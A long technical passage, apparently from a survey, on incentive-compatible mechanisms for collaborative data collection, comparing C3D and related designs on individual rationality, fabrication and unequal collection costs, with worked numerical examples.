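The calculation of α assumes that participants use the best possible estimator, the one with the smallest worst-case error. In the example, an unweighted average of all 500 points would have an error of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the weighted one. A designer who expected participants to use the unweighted average would have to add less noise to keep their penalties down. Participants could then weight the points, get better estimates than the designer had planned for, and collect less data. Because the check set is kept free of noise, μ still has a normal distribution given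 everything the participant sees, even though the noise depends on the data, so the best estimator can be worked out exactly.

Honest submission is a best reply in C3D, but not the only one. The noise depends only on the average of a submission, so a participant could submit a single number, the average of her 20 points, and do just as well, but the others would receive one point instead of 20. Chen and colleagues mention other equilibria, in which everyone adds the same constant to her data and subtracts it from her final estimate. Incentive compatibility ensures that no participant gains by departing from the recommendations, but one who is indifferent may still need another reason to follow them.

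C3D also satisfies individual rationality, because a participant remains free to work with her own data alone. She always does strictly better by taking part. If she threw away every noisy point and kept the 20 clean ones, she could collect 80 points of her own and have a penalty of 1.8.

### The cost of securing honesty

When all 25 participants follow the recommended strategies, each has a penalty of 0.74, compared with 1.04 at the equal division in plain pooling and 0.4 under the best plan. The social penalty is therefore 1.85 times its minimum. Data collection contributes 0.2 to each participant's penalty, as in the best plan, so the whole increase over the minimum comes from lower accuracy. The mechanism adds noise even when all participants are honest, because honest samples differ by chance.

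Chen and colleagues prove that this ratio is always below 2. With a = α²/n*, it equals

½ [(10a − 1)/(4a(m + 1)/m − 1) + 1].

The constant α² is always larger than n*, so a is above 1, which keeps the ratio below 2. As the pool grows, a approaches 1 and the ratio approaches 2, so the bound is close to the actual ratio in large pools. Members of large pools still do much better than they would alone. With 10,000 participants, each has a penalty of about 0.04, which is twice the best possible value but a fiftieth of the standalone penalty.

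For pools of up to four participants, C3D returns all the data without noise and recommends the equal division from the equilibrium of plain pooling, which is 25 points each for a pool of four. Free-riding does little harm in pools this small, where the social penalty is at most 1.25 times the minimum. But the rules then give no incentive to submit honestly, because a participant receives the same data whatever she submits.

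The designer could reasonably continue this arrangement in pools of five to nine participants, because the same formulas give the equilibrium of plain pooling a lower social penalty than C3D there. With five participants, each has a penalty of 1.2 in plain pooling and about 1.4 in C3D. From ten participants on, C3D has the lower social penalty.

### Two cases with better guarantees

C3D adds noise because participants are free both to submit what they like and to estimate as they like. Chen and colleagues show that the designer can do better if participants lack either freedom.

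If participants can withhold data but not invent or alter them, for instance because of regulation, the rule that demands a full share meets all three requirements, as it did for the four hospitals. Here, a participant who submits fewer than 20 points gets nothing back, so her penalty is at least 2. If she submits 20, her penalty is 0.4, and any further point would cost more to collect than it added in accuracy.

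Alternatively, participants may be able to fabricate data but have to accept the mechanism's estimate. The mechanism then adds noise to all of the others' data and gives each participant an unweighted average of her submission and the noisy points. The noise variance is proportional to the 2k-th power of the difference between her average and the others' average. With a higher k, the noise grows more sharply when a participant collects too little, so the designer needs less noise to make the last point worth collecting. Each participant's penalty is (2 + 1/k)σ√(c/m), which makes the social penalty 1 + 1/(2k) times its minimum. In the example, k = 1 gives a penalty of 0.6 and k = 5 gives 0.44. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier mechanism with payments, by Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou, in effect used k = 1.

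These guarantees disappear if participants can see the noisy data and compute their own estimates, because they could then weight the points and collect less. Individual rationality also needs a separate proof, since a participant who must accept the mechanism's estimate cannot fall back on her own. The paper's proof compares the penalty with 2σ√c, the penalty for working alone, but assumes that k is at least 2. With k = 1 and only two participants, each has a penalty of 3σ√c/√2, or 2.12 when σ = 10 and c = 0.01, compared with 2 alone. The recommended strategies are still an equilibrium, but both participants would do better alone. With three or more participants, the constraint holds for every k.

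### Beyond normal data

Chen and colleagues extend C3D to data with several dimensions and any distribution whose variance is below a known limit. The best estimator is hard to find here, so the equilibrium is only approximate. With m participants, a participant's penalty under the recommended strategies is at most 1 + 5/m times the lowest she could reach by departing from them, a factor of 1.2 for 25 participants. The social penalty is less than 2 + 10/m times its minimum. Individual rationality still holds exactly, and the proof follows directly from the value of the data each participant receives.

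Other tests use more than averages. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that any such test must use information hidden from the participants. Participants who know the test set, for example, can discard data that fit it badly. The paper's mechanism scores a dataset by how much it raises the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to a hidden test set. Submitting three copies of the same data would raise the score under a rule based on quantity, but here it makes the model overconfident and lowers the expected score.

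A designer without a test set can set aside part of each participant's data and use it to score the others, but she must not use it to score the participant who supplied it. When Sim and colleagues let participants be scored on their own data in an experiment, participants could raise their rewards by submitting data designed to predict their own test portion. In their main experiments, honest submission earned more than each of five kinds of manipulation, including withholding half the data and adding noise. The advantage could disappear when the test data were much noisier than the model assumed, because a less confident model then scored better.

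*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of normal data by comparing whole distributions. Its mechanism picks one point at random from the others' data and finds what fraction of their remaining points lie at or below it. It then predicts this fraction from the participant's submission and a known prior over distributions, treating the submission as her real data. Her loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true fraction. If she submits her real data, the mechanism makes the best prediction those data allow, so she cannot expect to do better by submitting anything else. Honest submission is therefore an exact equilibrium for any prior, and additional real data lower her expected loss as long as they remain informative. For text or images, the mechanism first converts each item into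 numerical features and averages the losses over them.

Simulations with yes-or-no data show why comparing averages isn't enough. The probability of a "yes" came from a prior centred on one half, and a participant could bring her average closer to the others' by adding invented data. Invented coin flips, for example, pull her average toward one half, and the prior makes the true probability more likely to lie near there. The proof for C3D shows that a normal prior creates a similar incentive to shrink normal data, so the yes-or-no form of the data is not the only cause. Both kinds of fabrication tested raised the new loss.

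A prior is hard to specify for text or images, so Clinton and colleagues also offer a version without one. It predicts the fraction directly from the participant's submission, supplemented with some of the others' data. If these together contain a points and the comparison set contains b, submitting honestly gives her an expected loss within ¼(1/a + 1/b) of the lowest possible. This guarantee is weak, because an honest participant's expected loss is at most that amount and no loss can be negative, so it does not rule out that some fabrication removes most of her loss. The evidence against this is experimental. When a participant with 500 real questions about Wikipedia articles added as many written by a small language model, her average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Comparing averages also detected this fabrication.

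The loss function measures only the quality of a submission, so the participation constraint becomes relevant when a designer ties rewards to the loss. In one of the paper's three examples, a buyer with a fixed budget B pays each participant B/m times one minus her loss, which lies between 0 and 1. Participants already have their data, and no payment can be negative, so nobody loses by joining.

In another setting, contributors pay to collect their data, and the paper proves individual rationality only for the buyer. Individual rationality for contributors follows from the same kind of argument that links incentive compatibility to participation in C3D. A contributor who collects and submits nothing has no costs and cannot receive a negative payment. If the mechanism allows this, incentive compatibility makes honest collection at least as good for her, so it cannot give her an expected loss.

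The remaining example is a form of federated learning without money or collection costs, in which the server gives each participant a model trained on a random part of the others' data. The server chooses the size of that part so that an honest participant's expected benefit is halfway between the value of her own data and the value of all the others' data. If her own data were worth 0.7 to her and the others' data 0.9, she would get 0.8 on average. This satisfies individual rationality whenever the others together hold more data than she does.

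## How firm the guarantee is: at equilibrium, at equal contribution, or whatever others do

C3D gives each of 25 participants a penalty of 0.74, compared with 2 for working alone, but only if the other 24 follow the designer's recommendations. If the others all submit nothing, a participant who has collected her recommended 20 points has only those points, and her penalty is 5.2. C3D still counts as individually rational because Chen and colleagues compare penalties assuming everyone follows the recommendations. Other papers use "individually rational" for guarantees that hold under different conditions.

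### Three guarantees with one name

Let P_i be participant i's standalone penalty, which is 2σ√c_i when she has one quantity to estimate.

- **IR at the recommended strategies.** If everyone follows the recommended strategies s*, she does no worse than her best result alone: p_i(M, s*) ≤ P_i. Chen and colleagues use this definition, and so do Clinton and colleagues for participants whose costs differ.
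- **IR at equal contribution.** Whatever amounts n_1, …, n_m the participants contribute, she receives a model at least as accurate as one trained on n_i points of her own: a_i(n_1, …, n_m) ≥ a(n_i). This is the definition of Karimireddy and colleagues, who also subtract her collection cost from both sides, where it cancels.
- **Always IR.** If she follows her recommended strategy, she does no worse than her best result alone, whatever the others do: p_i(M, (s*_i, s′₋ᵢ)) ≤ P_i for every combination s′₋ᵢ of the others' strategies, including fabrication.

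The stronger constraint in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* raises the benchmark instead, without widening the circumstances in which the guarantee holds.

A guarantee that holds in more circumstances can still be worth less. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) makes this point about the allocation of goods. Its constraint holds for every combination of the participants' values but ensures only that nobody ends up with a negative payoff. The constraint in an earlier model by Peter Cramton and colleagues holds only on average, but it ensures participants a larger payoff because they already own part of what is being allocated. Similarly, IR at equal contribution holds for all amounts of data, but its benchmark is a model trained on whatever the participant contributed, which may be far more data than she would have collected alone.

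### How the guarantees relate

Always IR implies IR at the recommended strategies, because those are among the strategies the others might use.

IR at equal contribution implies IR at the recommended amounts only when those amounts form an equilibrium. Let n_i° be the amount participant i would collect alone. If she switched from the recommended amount to n_i°, she would receive a model with accuracy at least a(n_i°), so her utility would be at least a(n_i°) − c_i n_i°, the most she can reach alone. She cannot gain by switching from an equilibrium, so her utility there is at least as high.

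If a plan is not an equilibrium, the designer may have led a participant to collect too much data. In the plan where one of four hospitals takes all twenty measurements, that hospital's error is 5, the same as if it had taken twenty measurements alone. The plan therefore satisfies IR at equal contribution, but the hospital's penalty is 25, compared with 20 if it worked alone and took fewer measurements.

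IR at equilibrium does not imply IR at equal contribution either. A server could send a useless model to anyone who contributes less than her recommended share. That would violate IR at equal contribution, yet every participant might do much better than working alone when all of them contribute their recommended shares.

Under IR at equal contribution, a participant who collects only her solo amount cannot end up below her standalone utility, however little the others contribute. She loses this protection if she collects more. In the earlier example, a participant whose samples cost 0.001 each would collect 215 alone, for a utility of 0.25. With 25 such participants, Karimireddy and colleagues' mechanism for collecting as much data as possible would have each of them collect about 594. If all do, each gets an accuracy of 0.85 and again has a utility of 0.25. But if the other 24 contribute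 nothing, a participant who has collected 594 samples gets an accuracy of 0.64 from her own samples alone, and a utility of 0.05.

The guarantee also fails if others fabricate data. Suppose a server averages 100 real measurements from one hospital with 100 invented ones whose average is 10 units off. The result is about 5 units off, for a squared error of about 25, compared with 1 if the hospital had used only its own data.

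### The cost of protection against everyone

Clinton and colleagues prove that always IR is very expensive. Consider a participant who has one quantity to estimate. The others might collect nothing, in which case nothing the mechanism returns can tell her anything about μ. She is then in effect working alone, and her penalty is at least

σ²/n_i + c_i n_i.

This equals her standalone penalty of 2σ√c_i when n_i = σ/√c_i and exceeds it at any other amount. Always IR does not allow her penalty to exceed 2σ√c_i, so her recommended strategy must have her collect exactly σ/√c_i points. She chooses this amount before the mechanism returns anything, so she collects just as much when the others are honest. Her collection cost alone is then c_i × σ/√c_i = σ√c_i, half her standalone penalty.

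This argument does not depend on the number of participants. With σ = 10 and c = 0.01, each participant must collect 100 points at a cost of 1, whether the pool has 5 members or 5,000. In C3D with 25 participants, a participant's total penalty is only 0.74. With several quantities, the argument applies to each one separately, and the costs again add up to half the standalone penalty.

The proof in the paper's appendix takes the same steps but has one inequality reversed. It puts the penalty below the standalone penalty when a participant collects some other amount, but the penalty should be above it. The theorem is also stated for participants with infinite costs, for whom it fails. Suppose two hospitals can each measure only one of two quantities, at a cost of 0.01 per sample, and each takes 100 measurements and shares them. Each has a penalty of 3. Their standalone penalties are infinite,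 so any arrangement is IR for them, but the theorem implies that their penalties are at least half the standalone penalties, and therefore infinite too.

For m participants with equal costs, the theorem gives a penalty of at least σ√c each and mσ√c in total. The social penalty is therefore at least √m/2 times its minimum, or 2.5 times for 25 participants and 5 times for 100. The bounds in the paper's illustration, 2σ√c each and 2mσ√c in total, are twice as high and do not follow from the theorem.

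With a single quantity, however, a further step can justify the higher figure. The others might invent numbers that look just like honest data. A participant who wants to keep her worst-case penalty at 2 even then has to average her own 100 points and ignore everything else, because no other estimator has a worst-case error that low. She cannot tell invented data from honest data, so she has to ignore honest data too. Her penalty is then 2 even if everyone is honest, and she gains nothing from the pool.

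The lower figure is close to what participants can reach if they can withhold data but not invent them. If all 25 participants collect and share 100 points each, each has an error of 0.04 and a cost of 1, for a penalty of 1.04. If the other 24 submit nothing, the remaining participant's penalty is 2.

Participants who estimate three or more quantities can also gain safely from others' data. Willard James and Charles Stein showed in 1961 that moving a set of averages slightly toward any fixed point lowers their total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. A participant can use the others' averages as that point. She does no worse than alone even if these are invented, and if they are honest and come from a very large pool, and she has ten equally costly quantities to estimate, her penalty falls to about 60 per cent of what it would be alone.

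### Dominant strategies

A designer might also want honest contribution to be a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for a participant whatever the others do. Clinton and colleagues show that the same bound applies here. If the others collect nothing, a participant does best to collect σ/√c_i points, so a dominant strategy must have her collect that many in every case. The cost of collecting them is half her standalone penalty.

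The result also follows from the bound for always IR. If participants can ignore the mechanism, the earlier argument that incentive compatibility implies individual rationality applies whatever the others do, so a dominant strategy is always IR.

Newer mechanisms have the same limit. Sim and colleagues, who score data against a hidden test set, also promise truthfulness only at equilibrium.

Auctions can offer much firmer guarantees. In most auctions, losing bidders pay nothing and the winner never pays more than she bid (National Technical University of Athens lecture slides, 2020). A bidder who bids no more than the object is worth to her therefore cannot lose money, whatever the others bid. She pays only after the winner is known, whereas a participant in a data pool pays for her data before she knows what she will get in return.

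Timing also matters in procurement. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) defines ex post individual rationality as allowing a provider to withdraw at the end, when the customer decides to hire her. The paper first designs its auction under the weaker interim constraint, then shows that the auction also meets the ex post constraint. In a data pool, a participant who withdrew at the end would not recover the cost of collecting her data.

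Letting a participant collect more data after she sees what the mechanism returns would solve part of the problem. If the pool were empty, a participant with 20 points could collect another 80 and end up with a penalty of 2. But this would not protect her against convincing fabricated data, because she would not know that she needed the extra points.

### Bad luck with the data

In the models of Chen and colleagues and of Clinton and colleagues, costs are public, but a participant does not know how the others will behave or what the samples will show. Like ex post participation, Always IR holds whatever the others do. But it holds only on average over the samples, as does IR at the recommended strategies.

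*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020) studies how someone with information can influence others by choosing what to reveal. An ex ante constraint there limits an average, and "erasing the expectation" turns it into a stricter ex post constraint that must hold in every case. No data pool could meet such a constraint for every possible set of samples, because a participant's own average might happen to be exactly right.

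Bad luck of this kind is common even in a good pool. If 25 participants each contribute 20 honest points, the average of all 500 has a fifth of the expected squared error that one participant would get by averaging 100 points of her own. Yet the pooled average is still further from the truth than hers about 27 per cent of the time.

Chance can also leave a participant worse off than working alone, even when she does better on average. In the federated-learning mechanism that Clinton and colleagues base on the Cramér–von Mises comparison, the value of the data behind her model falls in proportion to her loss. In the earlier example, her own data were worth 0.7 to her, the others' data 0.9 and her reward 0.8 on average. If her honest sample happens to produce a loss of more than twice the average, her reward is worth less than the 0.7 she would have had alone.

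### Weak and strict individual rationality

All three guarantees are weak, because they allow a participant to do exactly as well as her benchmark. Strict individual rationality would require her to do better. Researchers sometimes describe the strict version in prose but formally define the weak one. For example, Chen and colleagues introduce individual rationality as making participants "better off" than working alone, but their formal definition only requires that participants' penalty be no higher.

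Their mechanism satisfies the strict version. For example, in a pool of m participants, where m is between two and four, each participant has a penalty of σ√c(1 + 1/m). With σ = 10 and c = 0.01, the penalty is 1.5 for two participants and 1.25 for four, compared with 2 for a participant working alone.

Other mechanisms can leave participants no better off than working alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that their data-maximizing mechanism gives each participant exactly the utility it would have had alone, although they also write that the constraint would make a data-sharing law for self-driving cars a "win-win" that gives car companies higher utilities. When Clinton and colleagues minimize the social penalty subject to individual rationality, the participant with the lowest costs can also end up with exactly her standalone penalty.

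A participant who gains nothing by joining is indifferent, so any burden the model leaves out, such as filling in forms, could keep her away. A designer can prevent this by requiring each participant's penalty to be below her standalone penalty by some margin. In C3D with 25 participants, the margin is 1.26, so a participant would still join if enrolling added 1 to her penalty.

### What a distrustful participant should ask for

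A wide margin also gives some protection against others who don't do their share. In C3D, suppose that some of the other 24 participants submit nothing and the rest follow the recommendations. A participant with the recommended 20 points has a penalty of 1.06 if twelve of the others submit their data and 1.95 if only three do. She does worse than working alone only when the number drops to two, which raises her penalty to 2.24. IR at the recommended strategies doesn't guarantee this protection, which comes from how the mechanism works.

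She can protect herself further by collecting more than the recommended amount. The table shows her penalty in C3D both when everyone else follows the recommendations and when no one else submits anything.

| Points she collects | Penalty if all others follow | Penalty if the others submit nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 5.20 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 2.90 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

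Collecting 40 points instead of 20 leaves her 0.08 worse off if the others are reliable and 2.3 better off if they all submit nothing. The extra points are worth collecting if she thinks the chance of an empty pool is above about 3.5 per cent. Collecting 100 points protects her fully against an empty pool, and she still does better than she would alone if the others comply.

Extra data protect her much less against fabrication. If she follows C3D's recommendations and one invented number 1,000 units from the truth lands in the noise-free check set, it can shift her estimate by about 25 units. She could discard that obvious outlier, but smaller fabrications are harder to notice. Suppose all the others shift their data by 3 units, a difference that often arises by chance. If her average then differs from the check set's by 3, her estimate moves by about 2.6 units, giving a squared error of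 about 7.

Always IR would protect her against this, but with a single quantity it would leave her with a penalty of 2 even in an honest pool. She would gain more from audits that stop the others from inventing data. The designer could then use the rule that gives the others' data only to participants who submit a full share, and each of the 25 would have a penalty of 0.4. The others might still submit nothing, but she could see that happening and make up the shortfall herself if the rules let her collect more data afterwards.

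## When collection costs differ, the cheapest plan can break the constraint

When 25 participants have equal collection costs, each of them collects 20 data points under the plan with the lowest social penalty, and all of them are far better off than they would be alone. Requiring individual rationality therefore doesn't raise the social penalty. When costs differ, the participant with the lowest cost must collect all the data to minimize the social penalty. She may prefer to work alone, even if she can trust everyone else to follow the rules.

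### Three participants with different costs

Clinton and colleagues illustrate this with the three participants whose standalone penalties appeared earlier. All three want to estimate the same quantity, with σ = 10, and collecting a point costs 0.033 for participant 1, 0.066 for participant 2 and 0.1 for participant 3. If everyone receives all the data, a point lowers all three errors by the same amount whoever collects it, so the cheapest plan has participant 1 collect every point. The sum of the three errors and the collection cost, 3σ²/n + 0.033n, is smallest at n = 95 points.

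Participant 1 then has an error of 1.05 and a collection cost of 3.14, for a penalty of 4.19. Her penalty would be 3.63 if she worked alone.

| Plan | Points collected by 1, 2 and 3 | Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 | Social penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63, 5.14, 6.32 | 15.10 |
| Lowest social penalty | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19, 1.05, 1.05 | 6.29 |
| Participant 1 collects her solo amount and shares it | 55, 0, 0 | 3.63, 1.82, 1.82 | 7.27 |
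| IR-constrained optimum | 71.2, 6.7, 0 | 3.63, 1.73, 1.28 | 6.64 |

(The paper prints participant 3's standalone penalty as 6.23, with two digits swapped.)

The same thing happens in any group with a single cheapest participant. If her cost is c₁, the plan with the lowest social penalty has her collect σ√(m/c₁) points, which gives her a penalty of (√m + 1/√m)σ√c₁. This exceeds her standalone penalty of 2σ√c₁ whenever m is at least 2, and the gap widens as the group grows. With 25 participants, her penalty is 2.6 times what it would be if she worked alone.

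### The best plan that everyone would accept

Clinton and colleagues therefore look for the lowest social penalty among plans that leave nobody worse off than alone. Let n_ik be the number of points that participant i collects on quantity k, c_ik her cost per point, N_k the total number of points on that quantity, and P_i her standalone penalty. The designer chooses the amounts n_ik to minimize

Σ_k (mσ²/N_k + Σ_i c_ik n_ik)

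subject to

Σ_k (σ²/N_k + c_ik n_ik) ≤ P_i for every participant i.

In the first expression, mσ²/N_k is the combined error of all m participants on quantity k, and Σ_i c_ik n_ik is what they spend on measuring it. The second expression is participant i's own penalty, which is the sum of her errors and her spending. The problem assumes that everyone collects the planned amount, submits it honestly and receives the average of all the data. For given amounts of data, no other way of using the data produces a lower social penalty. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

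In the three-participant example, the solution has participant 1 collect about 71 points and participant 2 about 7. Moving work from participant 2 to participant 1 saves 0.033 per point without changing the total amount of data or anyone's error, so the designer does this until moving any more would make participant 1 better off alone. At that point, her penalty is exactly 3.63, the same as if she worked alone.

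Participant 2's 7 expensive points allow participant 1 to collect 16 more cheap ones. Without them, participant 1 would accept collecting exactly 55 points, because any other amount would raise her penalty above 3.63. Participant 2's points lower participant 1's error, so she can spend more on collection without being worse off. At the solution, one more point from participant 2 would allow one more from participant 1. Together, the two would cost 0.099 and lower the three errors by a total of 0.099, so the designer has no reason to add them.

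### What the constraint costs

In this example, individual rationality raises the social penalty by less than 6 per cent, from 6.29 to 6.64. It raises the penalty much more in a large group where only one participant can collect data.

Suppose participant 1 can collect points at a cost of c and the other m − 1 participants can't collect any. Nobody can contribute points to lower her error, so she will accept only her solo amount of σ/√c. All m participants then have an error of σ√c, and she also pays σ√c for collection, so the social penalty is (m + 1)σ√c. Without the constraint, it would be 2σ√(cm). The ratio is

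(m + 1)/(2√m),

which is 2.6 for 25 participants and about 5 for 100. The whole loss comes from participant 1's freedom to refuse, since the calculation assumes that everyone complies.

With one quantity to estimate, the constraint can never raise the social penalty by more than this, because the designer can ask the cheapest participant to collect as much data as she would alone and give everyone a copy, which nobody would refuse. If others can collect data at a higher cost, the designer can improve on that plan. The table shows the IR-constrained optimum for 25 participants when σ = 10, participant 1 pays 0.01 per point and the other 24 pay the same amount as each other. Without the constraint, the social penalty would be 10 in every row.

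| Cost per point for the other 24 | Points from participant 1 | Points from the others together | Social penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 480 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 172 | 188 | 12.4 |
| 0.04 | 162 | 102 | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 146 | 39 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 24.7 |
| Cannot collect | 100 | 0 | 26 |

The cheapest plan satisfies the constraint if enough participants share the lowest collection cost. If r of them divide the work equally, each has a penalty of (1/√m + √m/r)σ√c, which is no worse than working alone when r is at least m/(2√m − 1). A group of 25 needs three such participants, and a group of 100 needs six.

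### Which optimum to measure against

The price of stability, a measure of efficiency, usually compares the best equilibrium with the social optimum, as *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) explains. Clinton and colleagues replace the social optimum with the IR-constrained optimum. They argue that a designer can't expect strategic participants to reach the unconstrained optimum if some of them would refuse it even when everyone complied. The two benchmarks are the same when costs are equal, as in the model of Chen and colleagues.

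The choice of benchmark matters when only one of 25 participants can collect data. A mechanism in which she collects 100 points and shares them has a ratio of 1, the best possible, against the IR-constrained optimum, but 2.6 against the unconstrained optimum. The IR-constrained benchmark suits a designer who can neither compel nor pay anyone, because it measures only the losses that better rules might avoid. But a government deciding whether to make data sharing compulsory, or a funder deciding whether to pay for collection, needs the unconstrained benchmark to see how much is lost when participation is voluntary.

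Payments can remove that cost when everyone complies. In the three-participant example, participant 1 would accept the 95-point plan if the others paid her 0.56. If participant 2 paid 0.36 and participant 3 paid 0.20, their penalties would be 1.41 and 1.25, both lower than under the IR-constrained optimum. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy therefore measure welfare in their model of a data market against an optimum without participation constraints. They prove that in any equilibrium with honest submission, welfare falls short of this optimum by at least the difference in cost per point between the two cheapest contributors. Their mechanism, which takes a single point from the second cheapest contributor for checking, achieves this minimum shortfall.

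### A mechanism for unequal costs

The IR-constrained optimum is not an equilibrium of plain pooling. If participant 2 collected nothing, her penalty would fall from 1.73 to 1.41. Participant 1 could also lower her penalty, to 3.41, by collecting about 48 points instead of 71.

C3D deters this kind of free-riding, as well as fabrication, by adding noise to the others' data when a participant's average differs from theirs. But noise does little to deter someone who supplies most of the data herself. Even if the mechanism withheld all 7 of participant 2's points, participant 1's error would rise only from 1.28 to 1.41. Those 7 points are also too few to check her 71 precisely.

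Clinton and colleagues call their solution "Corrupt Based on Leverage". The leverage is how much a participant values the others' data, which the mechanism can degrade if her submission looks wrong. The designer first adjusts the plan so that the mechanism has enough leverage over everyone whose data it needs to check.

1. The designer starts with the IR-constrained optimum.
2. She looks for a participant whose standalone penalty on some quantity is at most four times her penalty on it under the current plan. She changes that participant's amount to what she would collect alone, σ/√c_ik, and repeats the search until nobody else qualifies. For that quantity, such a participant will get back only the average of her own data.
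3. She adds up the planned points on each quantity k to get a total, T_k. If any other participant is due to collect some points on k but fewer than σ²/(c_ik T_k), the designer raises her amount to that number.
4. Participants collect and submit their data. Anyone whose plan includes no points on a quantity receives the average of the others' data on it.
5. For each remaining participant, the mechanism compares her data with the others' and adds noise as in C3D, but it returns only the final weighted average.

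A participant who reaches the comparison in step 5 relies on others for more than three-quarters of the pooled data. Step 2 ensures that the planned total is more than twice what she would collect alone, while her own share is less than half of her solo amount. Step 3 prevents her share from being so small that no level of noise would make it her best choice.

With 25 participants who each have a collection cost of 0.01 per point, the adjustments change nothing. Each participant's standalone penalty of 2 is five times her penalty under the plan, so nobody qualifies in step 2, and the minimum in step 3 equals the planned 20 points. The mechanism then works like C3D, and each participant again has a penalty of 0.74.

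### When the adjusted plan is not enough

The designer uses these steps only if the IR-constrained optimum satisfies a further condition, which Clinton and colleagues call favorable. For every participant and every quantity, it requires that

σ²/N_k + c_ik n_ik ≤ 2σ√c_ik.

This applies individual rationality to each quantity separately. If there is only one quantity, it is the same as the original constraint, so it always holds. With several, it can fail because a participant may accept a loss on one in return for a larger gain on another.

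Hospitals A and B in the earlier example did this, so the condition fails for them even though sharing cut each hospital's total penalty by more than half.

In such cases the mechanism uses a simpler rule. For each quantity, the participant with the lowest cost collects as much data as she would alone and gets back only her own average, while everyone else receives the average of her data. She has no reason to collect a different amount or to lie, because her submission doesn't affect what she learns. The others have no reason to collect more, because another point would cost them more than it's worth. Hospitals A and B would each collect 100 points and have a penalty of 3, only 6 per cent above the best plan.

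### How strong the guarantees are

Clinton and colleagues prove that the recommended strategies form an equilibrium and that nobody does worse than they would alone. When the condition holds, the social penalty is at most 8 times the IR-constrained optimum. A factor of 4 comes from step 2, which can leave a participant with four times the penalty she had under the plan just before the designer reached her. The remaining factor of 2 arises because earlier adjustments may already have cut the total amount of data by up to half. When the condition fails, the fallback has a social penalty of at most √m times the optimum.

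The paper also states that the √m bound holds in every case, but the three-participant example can violate it. Since that example has only one quantity, the condition holds and the designer adjusts the plan. Participant 1 qualifies in step 2 because her standalone penalty equals her penalty under the plan. Participant 2 also qualifies because 5.14 is less than four times 1.73. If the designer adjusts them in that order, they collect 55 and 39 points and get back only their own averages, while participant 3 receives the average of all 94 points. The social penalty is then 9.84, or 1.48 times the optimum.

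The paper doesn't specify an order, however. If the designer considers participant 3 right after participant 1, participant 3 also qualifies, participant 2 still qualifies afterwards, and all three work alone. The social penalty is then 15.10, and its ratio to the optimum is 2.27, which is above √3 (about 1.73).

Each of the four hospitals qualifies in step 2, so it takes ten measurements, gets back its own average and has a penalty of 20, the same as if it worked alone. Under C3D's rule for small pools, each would have a penalty of 12.5. The three participants would also do better under the fallback, which gives them a social penalty of 7.27. A bound of 8 is useful in a large group, where working alone can lead to a penalty far more than 8 times that of the best plan, but it guarantees little in a small one. A designer with few participants should calculate their penalties under each rule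 before choosing one.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for participants with different costs. Each pair exchanges data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts they collected. A participant keeps everything she collects, so she can always do as well as she would alone. The rule also gives participants no reason to misreport their costs, whereas Clinton and colleagues assume the designer knows them.

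In the three-participant example, each participant would collect about 18 points under this rule. Their penalties would be 2.42, 3.03 and 3.65, so all of them would gain substantially, but the social penalty would be 9.10 because the participants with higher collection costs collect as much as the one with the lowest. Hakim and colleagues prove that no other collection amounts under their rule would help one participant without hurting another. Other rules could still be better for everyone. If the participants complied with a plan to collect 28, 22 and 20 points and share them all, their penalties would fall to 2.35, 2.88 and 3.43.

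One-for-one exchange also assumes that the data are real, and it gives nothing to a participant who can't collect any. If only one of 25 participants could collect data, the other 24 would receive none.

### Why some losses are unavoidable

The fallback's bound of √m grows with the number of participants. Clinton and colleagues prove that for some costs, every equilibrium of every mechanism without payments has a loss that grows at this rate.

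Their example has two quantities. Only participant 1 can measure the first, and only the other m − 1 participants can measure the second. Each measurement costs c. No participant can estimate both quantities alone, so every standalone penalty is infinite, and any plan with finite penalties satisfies individual rationality. The best plan collects σ√(m/c) points on each quantity and has a social penalty of 4σ√(cm). With 25 participants, σ = 10 and c = 0.01, that means 500 points on each quantity and a social penalty of 20.

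Participant 1 would have to collect all 500 points on the first quantity, although she would want only 100 for her own estimate. The mechanism could withhold the data on the second quantity, which she badly needs, unless she submits 500 points. But she could collect 100 points for her own use and submit 500 invented ones. Nobody else can measure the first quantity, so there would be no other data to check them against.

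To turn this into a proof, Clinton and colleagues have to show that some fabrication works against any mechanism. If participant 1 always invented data with an average near 1.729, for example, a mechanism could punish submissions near that value. In the proof, she therefore draws an imaginary mean at random from a very wide normal distribution, generates data around it, and submits what her equilibrium strategy would submit if those data were real.

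Her penalty is a worst case over all possible means, so her equilibrium strategy must work well whatever the true mean of the first quantity is, and therefore also on average over the imaginary means. The mechanism responds to invented data as it would to real data with the same values, so she learns as much about the second quantity as before. The proof shows that, as the distribution of imaginary means widens, she loses nothing by keeping her real data for her own estimate and submitting only invented data.

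Her real data then affect only her estimate of the first quantity. The number of points she collects, n, matters to her only through σ²/n + cn, which is lowest at n = σ/√c, or 100 points. She therefore collects 100 points in any equilibrium, because at any other amount she could do better by collecting 100 real points and submitting fabricated data.

With only 100 real points on the first quantity, each of the m participants has an error of at least σ√c on it. The social penalty is therefore at least mσ√c, which is √m/4 times the optimum. Including participant 1's collection costs and the second quantity's contribution raises the lower bound on this ratio to (√m + 1)²/(4√m), which is 1.8 for 25 participants and about 3 for 100.

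Clinton and colleagues' own mechanism does considerably worse here, with a social penalty of about 74, or 3.7 times the optimum. The favorable condition fails, so the fallback applies. The 24 participants who can measure the second quantity all have the lowest cost for it, and each collects 100 points and gets back only her own average. The designer could reduce the penalty by running C3D among those 24 participants for the second quantity.

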